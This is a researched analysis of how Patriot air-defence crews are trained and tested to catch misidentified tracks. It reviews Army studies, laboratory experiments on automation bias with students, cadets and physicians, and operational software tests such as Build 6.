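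When Ukrainian soldiers came to Fort Sill in 2023, instructors shortened and rearranged the usual training. This account comes from NTSA's *MISSILE DEFENSE*, an article from an American training and simulation industry association, which quotes the base's commander, Brigadier General Shane Morgan. The Ukrainians had more experience than most of the 5,000 American and foreign students who come for Patriot training each year. Their courses in air-battle management, launcher operation and maintenance ran at the same time, so presumably each soldier learned one job, whereas American enlisted operators learned both to operate and to maintain their equipment.

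Morgan called the programme "conditions-based", which normally means that students move on when they meet the standard, not on a fixed date. Hawley and Mares had recommended the same principle for American crews. The case suggests that experienced air defenders can learn Patriot faster if each specialises, but it offers little evidence of how fast a novice could learn the job. There seem to be no published figures comparing how often Ukrainian and American crews misidentified aircraft.

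### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Recent changes at Fort Sill have mostly reassigned teaching responsibilities. Johnson (2025), in *30th ADA Brigade realigns training responsibilities in reorganization ceremony*, reports that two training battalions now share the enlisted courses, while one trains all the officers and the other trains the warrant officers. The new repair specialty could affect crews sooner. Terrill reports that the Army sought volunteers for it from the existing Patriot specialties, in grades from private first class to sergeant first class. Those grades include the sergeants who should sit at the assistant's console, so recruitment could at first make crews less experienced.

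The biggest change is the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), a network that connects different radars and launchers so that a crew can use data from any radar to fire the most suitable weapon. The trade publication Inside Defense reported that the Army would give it to the first Patriot battalions from mid-2025, and all of them should have it eventually. With IBCS, a crew should be able to check more easily whether a second radar has detected the same object, a check that the crew that shot down the Tornado could not make. But the crew could also come to trust the combined picture too much, especially if the display does not show when data from different radars conflict.

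*Center supports battle command system from lab to field* (Skelley, 2025) describes some of the early training. Soldiers from units in Europe and South Korea visited an Army software centre in Alabama, where they tried the actual equipment and met the technical experts who would work alongside them in their units. The Army set up this support because it was rushing the system to units overseas. The support should help soldiers run the equipment and fix faults, but they will need other training to learn how the network can misidentify an aircraft.

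According to the U.S. Army, soldiers from a Patriot battalion used IBCS to shoot down two manoeuvring cruise missiles over New Mexico in October 2025. They identified both targets correctly and needed only one interceptor for each. Both targets were hostile, however, so the test did not show how well the crew would have recognised a friendly aircraft.

The gunnery tables will also have to change. Much of Table II covers the switches and displays of the old consoles, and later tables are designed for crews whose batteries fight mainly with their own radar. Until every battalion has the new system, the Army will have to train and certify crews on both systems, and an operator who moves to another battalion may have to learn a different console before returning to air-battle duty.

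## Two Army studies of teaching judgement to Patriot crews

Graves and colleagues concluded from their visits that Patriot units drilled crews hard on procedures but seldom gave them decisions to make. Their remedy was the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer, a desktop program meant to give new control officers and assistants a few hours of practice with the kinds of decisions that experts had faced over years. In a second study, published in 2019, Drzymala and colleagues asked soldiers which difficulties of supervising Patriot do the most harm. Rhett Graves, a psychologist at the Army Research Institute, worked on both studies, so where they agree, neither independently confirms the other.

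### Turning experts' experience into exercises

The trainer's designers asked 26 specialists at the air-defence school which situations force a crew to make a real decision, and sorted the answers into nine types. Some concerned equipment, such as whether a battery with a fault can keep fighting, or which launcher to reload first. Others were complicated attacks, such as swarms or volleys of different missiles. Three involved doubt about what a track was: a possibly misclassified anti-radiation missile, an order to fire when a friendly and a hostile aircraft have merged on the screen, and a wrong label that the crew must get corrected.

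The Army's own exercise scenarios were classified, so the team invented a war between fictional countries in the southeastern United States and armed the enemy with Cold War weapons described in public sources. It also left out Patriot's switches. A trainee sees a series of still pictures of the radar screen and a page of data sorted under headings the Army already teaches: mission, enemy, terrain, troops and time. The trainee then chooses or ranks possible actions and marks the facts that mattered most.

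The program compares these answers with the consensus of four Patriot specialists. For a ranked question, it squares the difference between the trainee's rank and the experts' rank for each option, then adds the squares. Options left unranked count as fourth. Suppose the experts put A first, C second and E third out of five options. A trainee who answers E, C, A gets 8 points, where 26 is the worst possible score, and the program would label the answer "related" to the experts'. A trainee who answers A, C and then an option that no expert chose gets only 2 points, which the program would label "similar".

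This is a sensible way to teach priorities, but it does not account for how dangerous each option is. If the third choice in the last example were firing on a friendly aircraft, the trainee would still see "similar" on the screen.

### The first module, step by step

In the opening module, the air-defence warning is white, meaning that an attack is unlikely, and the battery may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. The system then shows a track as a ballistic missile, but something about the track is odd. In the trial of the program, 14 soldiers chose to put the track on hold so that the system would not engage it, and 14 chose to report the anomaly. Nine asked the battalion post to verify the track, four preferred to wait and watch, and one would have set it for automatic engagement.

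When an unknown aircraft appeared next, 18 soldiers asked the battalion to verify the track, 13 waited, and two would have labelled it hostile. The published scores imply that the experts also chose to verify and wait, because the soldiers' points add up to the reported average only if those answers earned marks.

In the third problem, three unidentified aircraft fail to answer IFF. Eighteen soldiers asked for verification and 18 waited. When the program prompted them to identify the type of aircraft, nine chose reconnaissance drones, eight chose armed drones sent against air defences, and nobody chose "impossible to determine".

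Of the trainer's problems, these three most resemble the events of 2003. Twice as many soldiers asked for a check on the unknown aircraft as on the supposed missile, although a false missile track led to the shootdown near Karbala. The difference may mean little, because soldiers picked about two actions each, and many used theirs to hold fire and report.

The other 12 problems mostly ask trainees to rank attackers, predict what the enemy will do, or choose what to repair and reload. None of the answer options in the report's appendix mentions a friendly aircraft. Graves and colleagues had called fratricide the clearest sign of the training problem they wanted to address, but most of the program would make crews better at fighting off attacks rather than at recognising friendly aircraft.

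One advanced problem did expose a gap in knowledge. In it, ten ballistic missiles were on the screen and the IFF equipment was faulty. Three soldiers chose to wait for IFF to confirm that the missiles were hostile before preparing to engage them. IFF can't do that even when it works, because missiles don't reply to it.

### The trial at Fort Bragg

Twenty soldiers from one air-defence brigade tried the program in a classroom. Thirteen were tactical control assistants and four were warrant officers, and more than half had been in their current job for six months or less. No commissioned officers took part, although lieutenants usually serve as the control officer. In under three hours, the soldiers answered a questionnaire, worked through the five modules and answered two more questionnaires.

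| Module | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, beginner | 34 minutes | 76% |
| 2, intermediate | 36 minutes | 64% |
| 3, advanced | 23 minutes | 53% |
| 4, advanced | 28 minutes | 42% |
| 5, advanced | 12 minutes | 48% |

The scores fell as the problems got harder, so they cannot show whether anyone learned anything. Measuring learning would take two tests of equal difficulty, one before the training and one after. Even the small rise in the last module may be an arithmetic error. Its three problems list a total of 19 possible points, but the percentage is based on 15. With 19, the average would be 39%.

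The trainees were not under time pressure either. They averaged about nine minutes per problem, including instructions and feedback, whereas the crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute in all.

The main result comes from the soldiers' ratings of their own understanding and skill in 11 areas, on a scale from 0 to 7. The average rating rose by a statistically significant amount in six areas: setting priorities for tasks, revising those priorities, choosing which tracks to engage first, and anticipating one track splitting into several, an aircraft launching a missile, and a hostile formation's intentions. These averages rose by between half a point and just under one point.

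The skill that matters most for preventing fratricide, acting on an erroneous classification, was not among the six. Its average rose from 3.72 to 4.33, narrowly missing the usual threshold for statistical significance. That gain was bigger than some of those that passed, so the line between the six and the other five is not very meaningful. None of the six would pass the strictest common correction for running 11 tests at once. But all 11 averages rose, so the soldiers probably felt they had learned something.

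It is harder to say whether they had, because they gave both the "before" and "after" ratings at the end of the session, on the same scale. There is a decent argument for this method, since people often discover during training how little they knew and can then rate their earlier selves more accurately. But people who have just spent two hours on a course also have a reason to report an improvement. Training that made Patriot operators more confident but no more skilled would be worse than no training.

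The soldiers' answers in the trial are a reason to be cautious about self-reports. Sixteen of the 20 soldiers said they had already received training in methods for solving problems, including engagement problems, and 15 said they had practised critical thinking. Graves and colleagues had rarely seen such training in the units they observed. This brigade may have been unusually good, or the soldiers may have counted ordinary drills as critical thinking.

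The study had no comparison group and no later test of performance. Graves and colleagues give the small sample and the short evaluation as the main limits, and write that they "cannot definitively say" that the soldiers' decisions on operations had improved. They considered following the soldiers over time but judged it less feasible.

A stronger test was possible even at this scale. *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (Klein and Borders, 2016) describes a very similar method devised by Neil Hintze, a New York fire chief. Trainees rank options in a scenario and write down their reasons, then read how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why. Hintze had 14 new fire officers work through four scenarios with the experts' feedback and 15 others work through four without it. On the last scenario, agreement with the experts averaged 86.9 in the first group and 73.6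 in the second. In a later trial with 59 Marines, three hours of paper exercises on dealing with civilians improved agreement by 28% compared with a control group.

Both authors have ties to a company named after the method, and agreement with experts is not the same as performance in the field. But the comparison with a control group shows that people learned from the feedback, which the Patriot trial does not show. The Patriot trainer would plausibly also teach soldiers to answer more like its experts. It is much less certain that those soldiers would then question a false missile track on a real radar.

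Measuring agreement with experts also has a drawback when the standard is the consensus of only four people. Some soldiers objected that their own battery's procedures called for different answers. Two became visibly frustrated, particularly where they had given low priority to a swarm of Harpy drones that the experts considered a serious threat. Graves and colleagues saw such arguments as useful material for an instructor, and two warrant officers who worked through the program together had good discussions about the experts' reasoning. The team therefore recommended spreading the modules over several sessions with time for discussion. Those discussions would need qualified leaders, whom the Army has long had trouble finding.

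### Which problems soldiers thought most harmful

Drzymala and colleagues gave each soldier eight cards, each describing a problem in supervising an automated system, and asked the soldier to rank the problems by how much they could harm a mission. The problem ranked most harmful received eight points, and the one ranked least harmful received one.

| Problem | Average score | Most common score |
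|---|---|---|
| Incomplete understanding of how the system works | 6.9 | 8 |
| Failing to combine critical information into situation awareness | 5.6 | 6 |
| Not understanding one's own role in the tactical situation | 5.1 | 7 |
| Fixing attention on one thing and neglecting the rest | 4.8 | 6 |
| Losing track of the system's mode | 4.3 | 5 |
| Identifying tracks when information conflicts | 3.8 | 4 |
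| Automation bias | 3.0 | 1 |
| Managing settings and controlling fire at the same time | 2.8 | 1 |

The soldiers disagreed a good deal more than the averages show, most of all about automation bias, which at least one ranked first and many ranked last.

Most of the soldiers attributed its low ranking to the Army's repeated warnings. If they were right, the reforms after 2003 had worked, at least on this point.

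The less comforting reading is that people who rely too much on a system have trouble noticing that they do. This fits the warrant officers' greater concern, which they showed whether they were operating, training or evaluating. Experienced soldiers also pointed out that operators may rely on the system for more than its firing recommendations, and that this gets worse as vigilance fades during a long shift. A soldier who has learned not to trust the machine's decisions about firing may still accept the information it provides about everything that leads up to the shot.

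The ranking doesn't show which reading is right, because it records opinions about harm, not how often anyone made the error. It also ranks causes and their effects as if they were separate. The interviews suggested that automation bias often starts with ignorance, because an operator who doesn't know how a maintenance fault or the environment distorts the picture has no reason to doubt it. Anyone who sees it this way would rank incomplete understanding at the top and automation bias lower, without thinking bias harmless.

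Some of the other low rankings look too optimistic given what happened in 2003. Several soldiers dismissed confusion about modes because training covers it, though others warned that it could lead to fratricide. Most thought identification was safe if they followed procedure, partly because several people check each track. But near Karbala, having several people check the same track made everyone more confident in a mistake.

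Soldiers told the researchers that they had learned much of what they knew about the system by studying it on their own, particularly on deployment, when they had time and a real system to work with. So the Army had certified crews before they learned much of what they considered most important.

### Measuring how a crew supervises

The study proposes seven changes to training, two of which deal directly with the top-ranked problem. Instructors should explain why the system does something and what its limits are, as well as how to operate it. Crews should also discuss scenarios away from the console to learn to trace the "third and fourth order effects" of an action. For example, an operator who changes a setting to deal with one threat should be able to say how the change will affect what the radar shows ten minutes later.

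Three more proposals concern teamwork. Crews would learn early how the whole command network fits together, so that they know who else might have better information about a track. They would study crew coordination before their first exercises, because they now learn it mostly by trial and error. They would also learn one another's jobs before deploying, since one person often ends up doing two jobs on deployment. Another proposal is to teach crews which data and messages contribute to situation awareness and where these come from.

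The remaining proposal, standard measures of supervisory skill, matters most for judging whether the others work. Evaluators mainly record outcomes, such as whether the crew destroyed the missile and avoided fratricide, so a crew that never checks a label can score as well as one that does.

Measuring behaviour would separate the two. An evaluator could record whether the operator compared a missile label with the track's speed and height, asked whether another radar had detected it, or knew which mode the battery was in. Operators have far more chances to make these checks than they have encounters with mislabelled friends. If a crew fights 30 simulated battles with five tracks worth checking in each, evaluators get 150 observations. For a crew that checks 70% of the time, they could estimate the rate to within about seven percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if the crew's habits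 vary from battle to battle.

Deciding what to record is difficult. Drzymala and colleagues argue that supervisory skills can be observed in behaviour, but they don't supply a finished scale. Their interviewees disagreed about situation awareness. Some said evaluators could see it directly, others said evaluators could only infer it, and some said its absence became clear only in the review afterwards. If crews know that an evaluator is counting checks, they may also learn to recite them as a drill. Evaluators would have to show that crews who score well on these measures also make fewer mistakes with tracks they haven't seen before.

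The problem extends beyond Patriot. *Using Tactical Decision Games* (2025) states that quantitative methods for measuring military decisions under uncertainty are still limited, partly because two competent commanders may reasonably accept different risks.

Neither Army study seems to have led to a published follow-up by late 2026. The Army Research Institute gave copies of the trainer to the air-defence school, the SPEAR team and the brigade that tested it, but there are no public figures on how many crews used it or how they performed afterwards. There is also no public sign that the Army adopted standard measures of supervisory skill.

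The arrival of IBCS would be a natural time for evaluators to start recording how crews check a track, because they have to rewrite their exercises for the new consoles anyway. If they started while some battalions still used the old consoles, they could compare the two groups. Drzymala and colleagues had the new network in mind and watched three days of operational testing of the integrated system it belongs to. According to GTRI (2025), the Georgia Tech research institute that has supported IBCS since 2004, the Army approved IBCS for full-rate production in April 2023.

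## Laboratory experiments on training people to question automated advice

Neither Army study compared trained operators with untrained ones. Psychologists have made such comparisons outside air defence since the 1990s, usually with students who do a simulated job with an automated aid that is sometimes wrong. They distinguish two errors that come from relying on the aid too much. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid gave no alert. A commission error is following wrong advice, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. A crew that fires on a friendly jet because the software labelled it a missile makes a commission error.

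### Warnings, rules and a second person

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes two experiments in a simulated cockpit. Students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges, and an automated aid told them when to press a button. In one experiment, 80 students worked either with the aid or without it. Overall, students with the aid handled about 89 of 100 events correctly, compared with 84 for those without it. But the aid gave no alert for six of the events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.4 of these, compared with 0.2 for students without it.

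The other experiment tested remedies on 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. This time the aid also gave six wrong instructions, which a look at the gauges or the map would have exposed. All the students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right, so even the comparison group had received a warning. The groups differed in what else they heard during training:

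| Instruction | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid | 3.84 |
| You must check the aid | 3.31 |
| You must check the aid, and here is how people come to over-rely on such aids | 2.59 |

The explanation made a statistically significant difference, but a plain order to check and the word "Verify" on the screen beside each instruction did not. Even the students who heard the explanation followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. These results make it less likely that the Army's repeated warnings had eliminated automation bias, which is what many of the Patriot soldiers who ranked it low believed.

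Adding a second person made no measurable difference either. This is discouraging for crews that rely on two people to catch a wrong label, but the test was hard because the second student had to work through 75 multiplication problems and could not press the buttons. A Patriot crew divides its work more sensibly, and the Navy's experiments suggest that people can learn to back each other up better.

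Holding people accountable for their decisions has had mixed results. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) proposed it as a remedy in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, based on their experiments. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues held professional pilots accountable, performance did not change significantly. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but this was only a correlation. Conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments. Making Patriot operators answer only for fratricide would also encourage them to hold fire.

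Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Skitka's figures support this if "prevented" means eliminated, but the explanation did cut the share of wrong instructions that students followed from 64% to 43%. A reduction of that size would be well worth having if it carried over to missile battery crews.

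### Letting trainees see the aid fail

In an early experiment by Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin, some trainees received false diagnoses from an automated aid during practice, while others were only told that it might fail. The first group checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not search any harder for problems when the aid reported none, according to the summary in Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*.

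Bahner and colleagues then reversed the experiment and had the aid miss faults during training. They recruited 24 engineering students to run a spacecraft's simulated life-support system, and later excluded one for not following the procedure. When something broke, the aid normally raised an alarm, named the fault and listed the repair steps. To check the aid, a student could call up tank levels, gas flows and a graph of the last four minutes, each of which stayed on the screen for ten seconds.

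The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day they trained with the aid. All of them were told that it could fail and that they should check it, but for half of them it also missed two of the ten faults in training. They then took a 100-minute test with 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Warned only | Warned, and saw two missed faults in training |
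|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The gap on the first missed fault is very large, even for such a small group. It closed as soon as the students who had only been warned were caught out once, so they learned from a single failure what the warning had not taught them. A simulator can provide that failure cheaply and safely, whereas the first failure on a real watch might kill someone.

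Students who had learned to look for faults that the aid overlooked were no better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis. With only 23 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement. But in the early experiment, people who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses were likewise no better at noticing faults it overlooked. This makes it more believable that people learn to distrust the particular function they have seen fail.

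This is partly sensible, since an aid can be good at one task and poor at another. But it is a problem for training because Patriot's software has many functions that can fail. A crew that has practised with false missile tracks may check every missile label but still accept an "unknown" label on a friendly aircraft, or fail to notice that the system has merged two tracks into one. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training cover failures of every main function, though armies can do this only for the failures they know about.

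Of the 17 or so students who followed the wrong diagnosis, most had looked at only part of the relevant data. About a fifth, three or four people, had called up everything they needed to reject the diagnosis but followed it anyway. They may have looked at the numbers without taking them in, or noticed the conflict and accepted the aid's diagnosis, and some may not have known what the numbers implied. Log files of mouse clicks cannot show which explanation is correct.

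Checking more seemed to help most people. Students who later rejected the wrong diagnosis had looked at an average of 89% of the relevant data on the earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. But an evaluator who only counted checks would give full marks to the three or four students who checked everything and still got it wrong. Crews also need practice at saying what a reading implies. An operator who calls up a track's speed has to know what speed would rule out a missile, and be willing to act on the reading while the screen still shows a missile.

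### Telling people how reliable the aid is

Instructors could also tell trainees how often the aid makes errors, so that they know how carefully to check its advice. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested this idea in 2009 with a simulated identification aid for infantry. A device on the soldier's rifle queries a transponder on a friend's helmet, much as Patriot queries an aircraft's IFF. If there is no reply, the target may be an enemy or a friend with faulty equipment. Participants who were told the aid's reliability adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately than those who had to work it out themselves. Similar experiments have had inconsistent results, and in some, people made little use of the reliability figure.

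To use the figure well, a crew has to know what share of the targets in view are friends as well as how often the equipment fails. Suppose a friend's transponder fails 10% of the time. If half the targets in view are friends, one that doesn't reply is a friend in about 9% of cases. If 99% are friends, as was roughly true of aircraft over Iraq in 2003, one that doesn't reply is a friend in about 91% of cases.

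Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation, right or wrong at random, from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", while others read that it was still in testing. For AI advice, the more reassuring description raised the rate of changed answers by less than two percentage points.

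People's existing knowledge of AI mattered more. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. If they are right, a short introductory course could leave complete beginners more trusting of AI than before.

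The curve is limited evidence for two reasons. Horowitz and Kahn measured what people already knew rather than teaching them, so people with more background may also have differed in other ways. Changing an answer was also not always a mistake, because about half the advice was correct. Participants averaged 2.65 out of 5 in the practice rounds, about what they would have scored by guessing, so many had little reason to stick with their first answer.

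### Cadets, physicians and radiologists

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, who take classes on working with AI. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier pictures, where a careful look was enough to check the advice, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. After adjusting for practice scores, background in AI and several other differences, they estimate that cadets followed about 8% of the wrong recommendations and the public about 18%.

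This is encouraging, but the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point. They scored 77% in practice, compared with 52% for the public, and people who can do a task themselves need advice less. They also took the test in 2025, three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. Kahn and colleagues write that they cannot definitively prove that training made the difference. If it did, that training was an education lasting years, much longer than any course on a console.

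Shorter courses have left people vulnerable to wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions. These physicians scored 73.3%, while those with error-free suggestions scored 84.9%.

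NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the physicians consulted the advice, so the drop is probably larger among those who did. The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not fully protect physicians from wrong advice, but because it had no untrained group, it does not show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

Long professional experience gives partial protection. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The opening run resembles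 the drills that Patriot crews did before 2003, in which the software was nearly always right. Even experts were open to serious error after only ten correct suggestions, but the study had no group without them, so it could not show how much they contributed.

### When the advice is right

A crew can also err by rejecting correct advice, and if the advice concerns a real missile, people on the ground may die. Researchers call a general reluctance to follow machines "algorithm aversion". Kahn and colleagues cite USS Vincennes as an example, writing that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew rejected that identification. Fogarty's inquiry does not support that description, because the system held correct data on the aircraft under an "assumed enemy" label.

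Kahn and colleagues count cadets as rejecting correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice. These figures probably overstate the problem, because the number of trials analysed is close to the number of all easier trials with AI advice, which suggests that the count includes people who already had the right answer and had nothing to change. If cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice, roughly half of those who needed the correction accepted it, compared with about a fifth of the public. On this rough estimate, the cadets were better than the public at both rejecting bad advice and accepting good advice.

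A change in people's general willingness to follow advice can easily look like better judgement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's overall advice, while others also saw separate advice for each kind of data, explanations, or both. The share of good decisions, meaning that people followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice, rose from 61.8% with the plainest display to 66.9% with the fullest. But people with the fuller displays were no better at telling good advice from bad. They made more good decisions because they followed the AI more often and it was usually right, so following it every time would have scored 75%.

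Training that makes people suspicious can produce the same illusion in reverse. Signal detection theory can separate suspicion from judgement. It measures a crew's ability to tell correct labels from wrong ones as *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the share of correct labels the crew accepts, *F* is the share of wrong labels it accepts, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A crew that accepts 98% of correct missile labels and 80% of wrong ones has a *d′* of about 1.2.

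Suppose a course halves the acceptance of false labels, from 80% to 40%, only by making the crew warier. Then *d′* stays at 1.2, and the crew accepts 83% of the correct labels. With nine real missiles and two false ones, as in Iraq in 2003, the course would on average prevent 0.8 mistaken shots and make the crew refuse 1.3 more real missiles. With 200 real missiles and two false ones, it would prevent the same number of mistaken shots but make the crew refuse about 30 more real missiles. The starting figures are invented, but they show why the right amount of suspicion depends on how many real missiles the crew faces for each false one. Some of the refused missiles would land in empty desert or be intercepted by another battery, but others would not, and a single hit on a barracks could kill far more people than shooting down a jet. The students in Berlin also had time to check the advice,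 which a Patriot crew may not have.

A course that improves judgement would reduce both errors, accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice, or at least reduce one without increasing the other. The published results from Skitka and from Bahner and colleagues do not include how often trained students rejected correct advice, so part of the improvement could come from greater distrust of all advice. Bahner's students did look at more data after seeing missed faults, as they would if their judgement were starting to improve.

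There is better evidence for giving people information about the particular case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this with 72 physicians who had AI training. All of them could consult ChatGPT on six cases, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light showing how three other AI models rated the accuracy of its answer. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Distrusting every answer would have lowered their scores on the three sound cases, so the higher overall score suggests that they became more selective. Because the same physicians saw both the traffic light and the accuracy figure, the effects of the two cannot be separated.

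The traffic light changed the display rather than the physicians' training. Like a second radar for a Patriot crew, it gave the physicians evidence from outside the system that had made the recommendation. It would fail in the same way as the second battery near Karbala if all the models made the same mistake.

### From a laboratory session to a long watch

Few of these experiments used soldiers, and those that did were small. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, for example, used twelve soldiers to study decisions to fire on friendly troops. The use of students is less of a problem for the general conclusion than it might seem, because pilots, physicians and experienced radiologists also followed bad advice. The size of any training effect is much less certain, because Patriot operators know their equipment far better than a student who has had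 two practice runs. They also have stronger reasons to get the answer right than course credit or the €40 that Bahner's students received, and they may fear for their own lives.

The frequency of failures is a bigger obstacle to applying these results to Patriot crews. Skitka's aid failed 12 times in under an hour, and the Berlin aid failed three times in 100 minutes. People who see failures that often are regularly reminded to keep checking, but a Patriot crew may go an entire deployment without seeing a friendly aircraft labelled as a missile. The experiments are therefore more likely to overstate than understate how well the same training would work late in a deployment.

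The participants also had good evidence for checking the automated advice. Skitka's gauges were always right, and the Berlin students could call up all the information they needed. The crew that shot down the Tornado had far less to check the system's label against.

The finding most likely to apply to air-defence crews is that people learn to watch for the kind of failure they have experienced. The Berlin experiments found this in both directions, and it fits Hawley's account of crews who coped with rehearsed incidents but faltered in operational tests when events differed from what they had rehearsed. How long the effect of training lasts is unknown. Bahner's students were tested on the same day they trained with the aid, while a fully certified Patriot crew may go a year between evaluations.

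## Operational tests and the rules that require trained operators

Before the Army issues a weapon or a new version of its software, ordinary soldiers use it in an operational test. This is the best chance to measure how the crew and machine perform together. Engineers may accept software that occasionally mislabels a jet because they expect the crew to catch the error, while trainers leave such cases out of their courses because they expect the software to be right. Only a joint trial is likely to show, before combat, that crews are unprepared to catch these errors.

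Hawley and Mares define a good result as one in which soldiers, not the automated system, make the firing decisions. Accepting the system's recommendations uncritically doesn't count. Testers could measure this by running the same simulated air battles twice, first with the software firing unsupervised and then with a crew in charge. If the software alone fired on ten friendly aircraft and the crew stopped eight of those shots, supervision prevented 80% of the mistakes. Testers would also have to count the hostile missiles that got through because the crew hesitated.

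The old Patriot assessments that Hawley reviewed included nothing of this kind. Evaluators looked at controls, displays and symbols, and relied heavily on questionnaires and interviews with experienced users. Those methods suited a system operated by hand, but evaluators kept using them as the crew's job became supervision. Operators' opinions are also a weak measure of new equipment, because those unfamiliar with it often "don't know what they don't know".

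### The Build 6 test

Post-Deployment Build 6 was a Patriot software release meant to correct many of the faults behind the 2003 shootdowns. The Army tried it in a limited user test, a smaller kind of operational test, for which the soldiers prepared from autumn 2005 to summer 2006. Hawley's team, then working on the Patriot Vigilance Project, evaluated the human side.

The Army also used the test to try a new command arrangement that added a larger team, the Fire Coordination Center, to the battalion's command post. If the arrangement worked, this team would take over firing decisions from the two people in a battery's control station and from the battalion post above them. The Army had to show that the larger team understood the air picture better and could still decide in time.

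It is unclear how much time a team would have. Hawley's figure of less than ten seconds refers to the Tornado, but he gives no source for it, so the British board's figure of about a minute is easier to trust. On either figure, a team that needed two minutes to build a better picture would have been too slow to help the Tornado.

The soldiers first learned to use the new equipment and then practised as a unit. Trainers completed the scheduled events, but individuals and crews did not reach their performance objectives. Hawley's team saw that the training gave too little attention to air battles, the unit's main task in the test, and that it had low standards, unsuitable teaching methods and poor feedback after exercises.

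The test went ahead, and crews again engaged friendly aircraft. Hawley calls these mistakes and the conditions that lead to them "all-too-frequent". The system sometimes dropped a track, which can leave an aircraft with a new track and no confirmed identity. It also sometimes mismatched reports from different radars, so one object could take on another's label. Units also lost their network connections, which they needed to check identities.

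Poor preparation made these results hard to interpret. Suppose the old software mislabels four friendly aircraft during a test and the new software mislabels two. A well-trained crew that stops 90% of mistaken shots would shoot down 0.4 friendly aircraft on average with the old software. A poorly trained crew that stops 40% would shoot down 1.2 with the new software, making the better software look three times as dangerous.

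Hawley proposes verifying that crews are competent before a test. Testing only competent crews would show what the software can do, but it could hide what will happen when the Army issues it to units with ordinary training. If most Patriot crews are as poorly prepared as the test unit, that unit's mistakes are a fair forecast of mistakes in the field. A better test would compare crews of verified competence with ordinarily trained ones, which would also measure how much the extra training improves crews' performance.

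Instead, the testers often restricted or scripted events to work around the crews' weaknesses, a practice Hawley calls "re-scripting". The Government Accountability Office calls a trial a "hollow test" when it meets the requirement to hold one but adds little knowledge. A crew that knows roughly what is coming can pass a test using routine expertise, so testers learn less about the crew's judgement the more closely they script events.

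The Army Evaluation Center concluded that Build 6 demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard provided. Yet Hawley reports "enormous pressure" on his team to support a conditional release of the software, with a promise to fix the problems later. Those requesting the release mostly ignored the crews' poor performance and training.

Hawley does not say how many friendly aircraft the crews engaged, or how many they could have engaged. He was also an advocate for retraining, and the test supported his case. The evaluation centre's conclusion makes his account more credible, though he is also the public source for that conclusion. Together they are good evidence that the Army knew about a training problem before it released the software. They do not show whether Build 6 made mistaken engagements more or less likely than the version it replaced.

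### Later tests of Patriot and its successor

After Build 6, the Army planned to base test units' preparation on how well they performed rather than on whether they had completed a list of events. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees the services' testing, still found training inadequate for complex engagements in tests of two later versions, Builds 6.5 and 7. Before the Build 7 test, the Army's personnel system had moved many of the unit's experienced operators elsewhere, which undid part of the preparation.

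The networked successor, IBCS, had a different problem in its first limited user test, in 2016. The test office judged its software neither mature nor stable, and the Army delayed fielding by several years while the contractor worked on the software. Late tests can therefore have large effects when they expose equipment faults. The repeated findings about Patriot operators had no comparable effect on Patriot's software releases, which fits Hawley's complaint that nobody had to produce a plan for fixing training.

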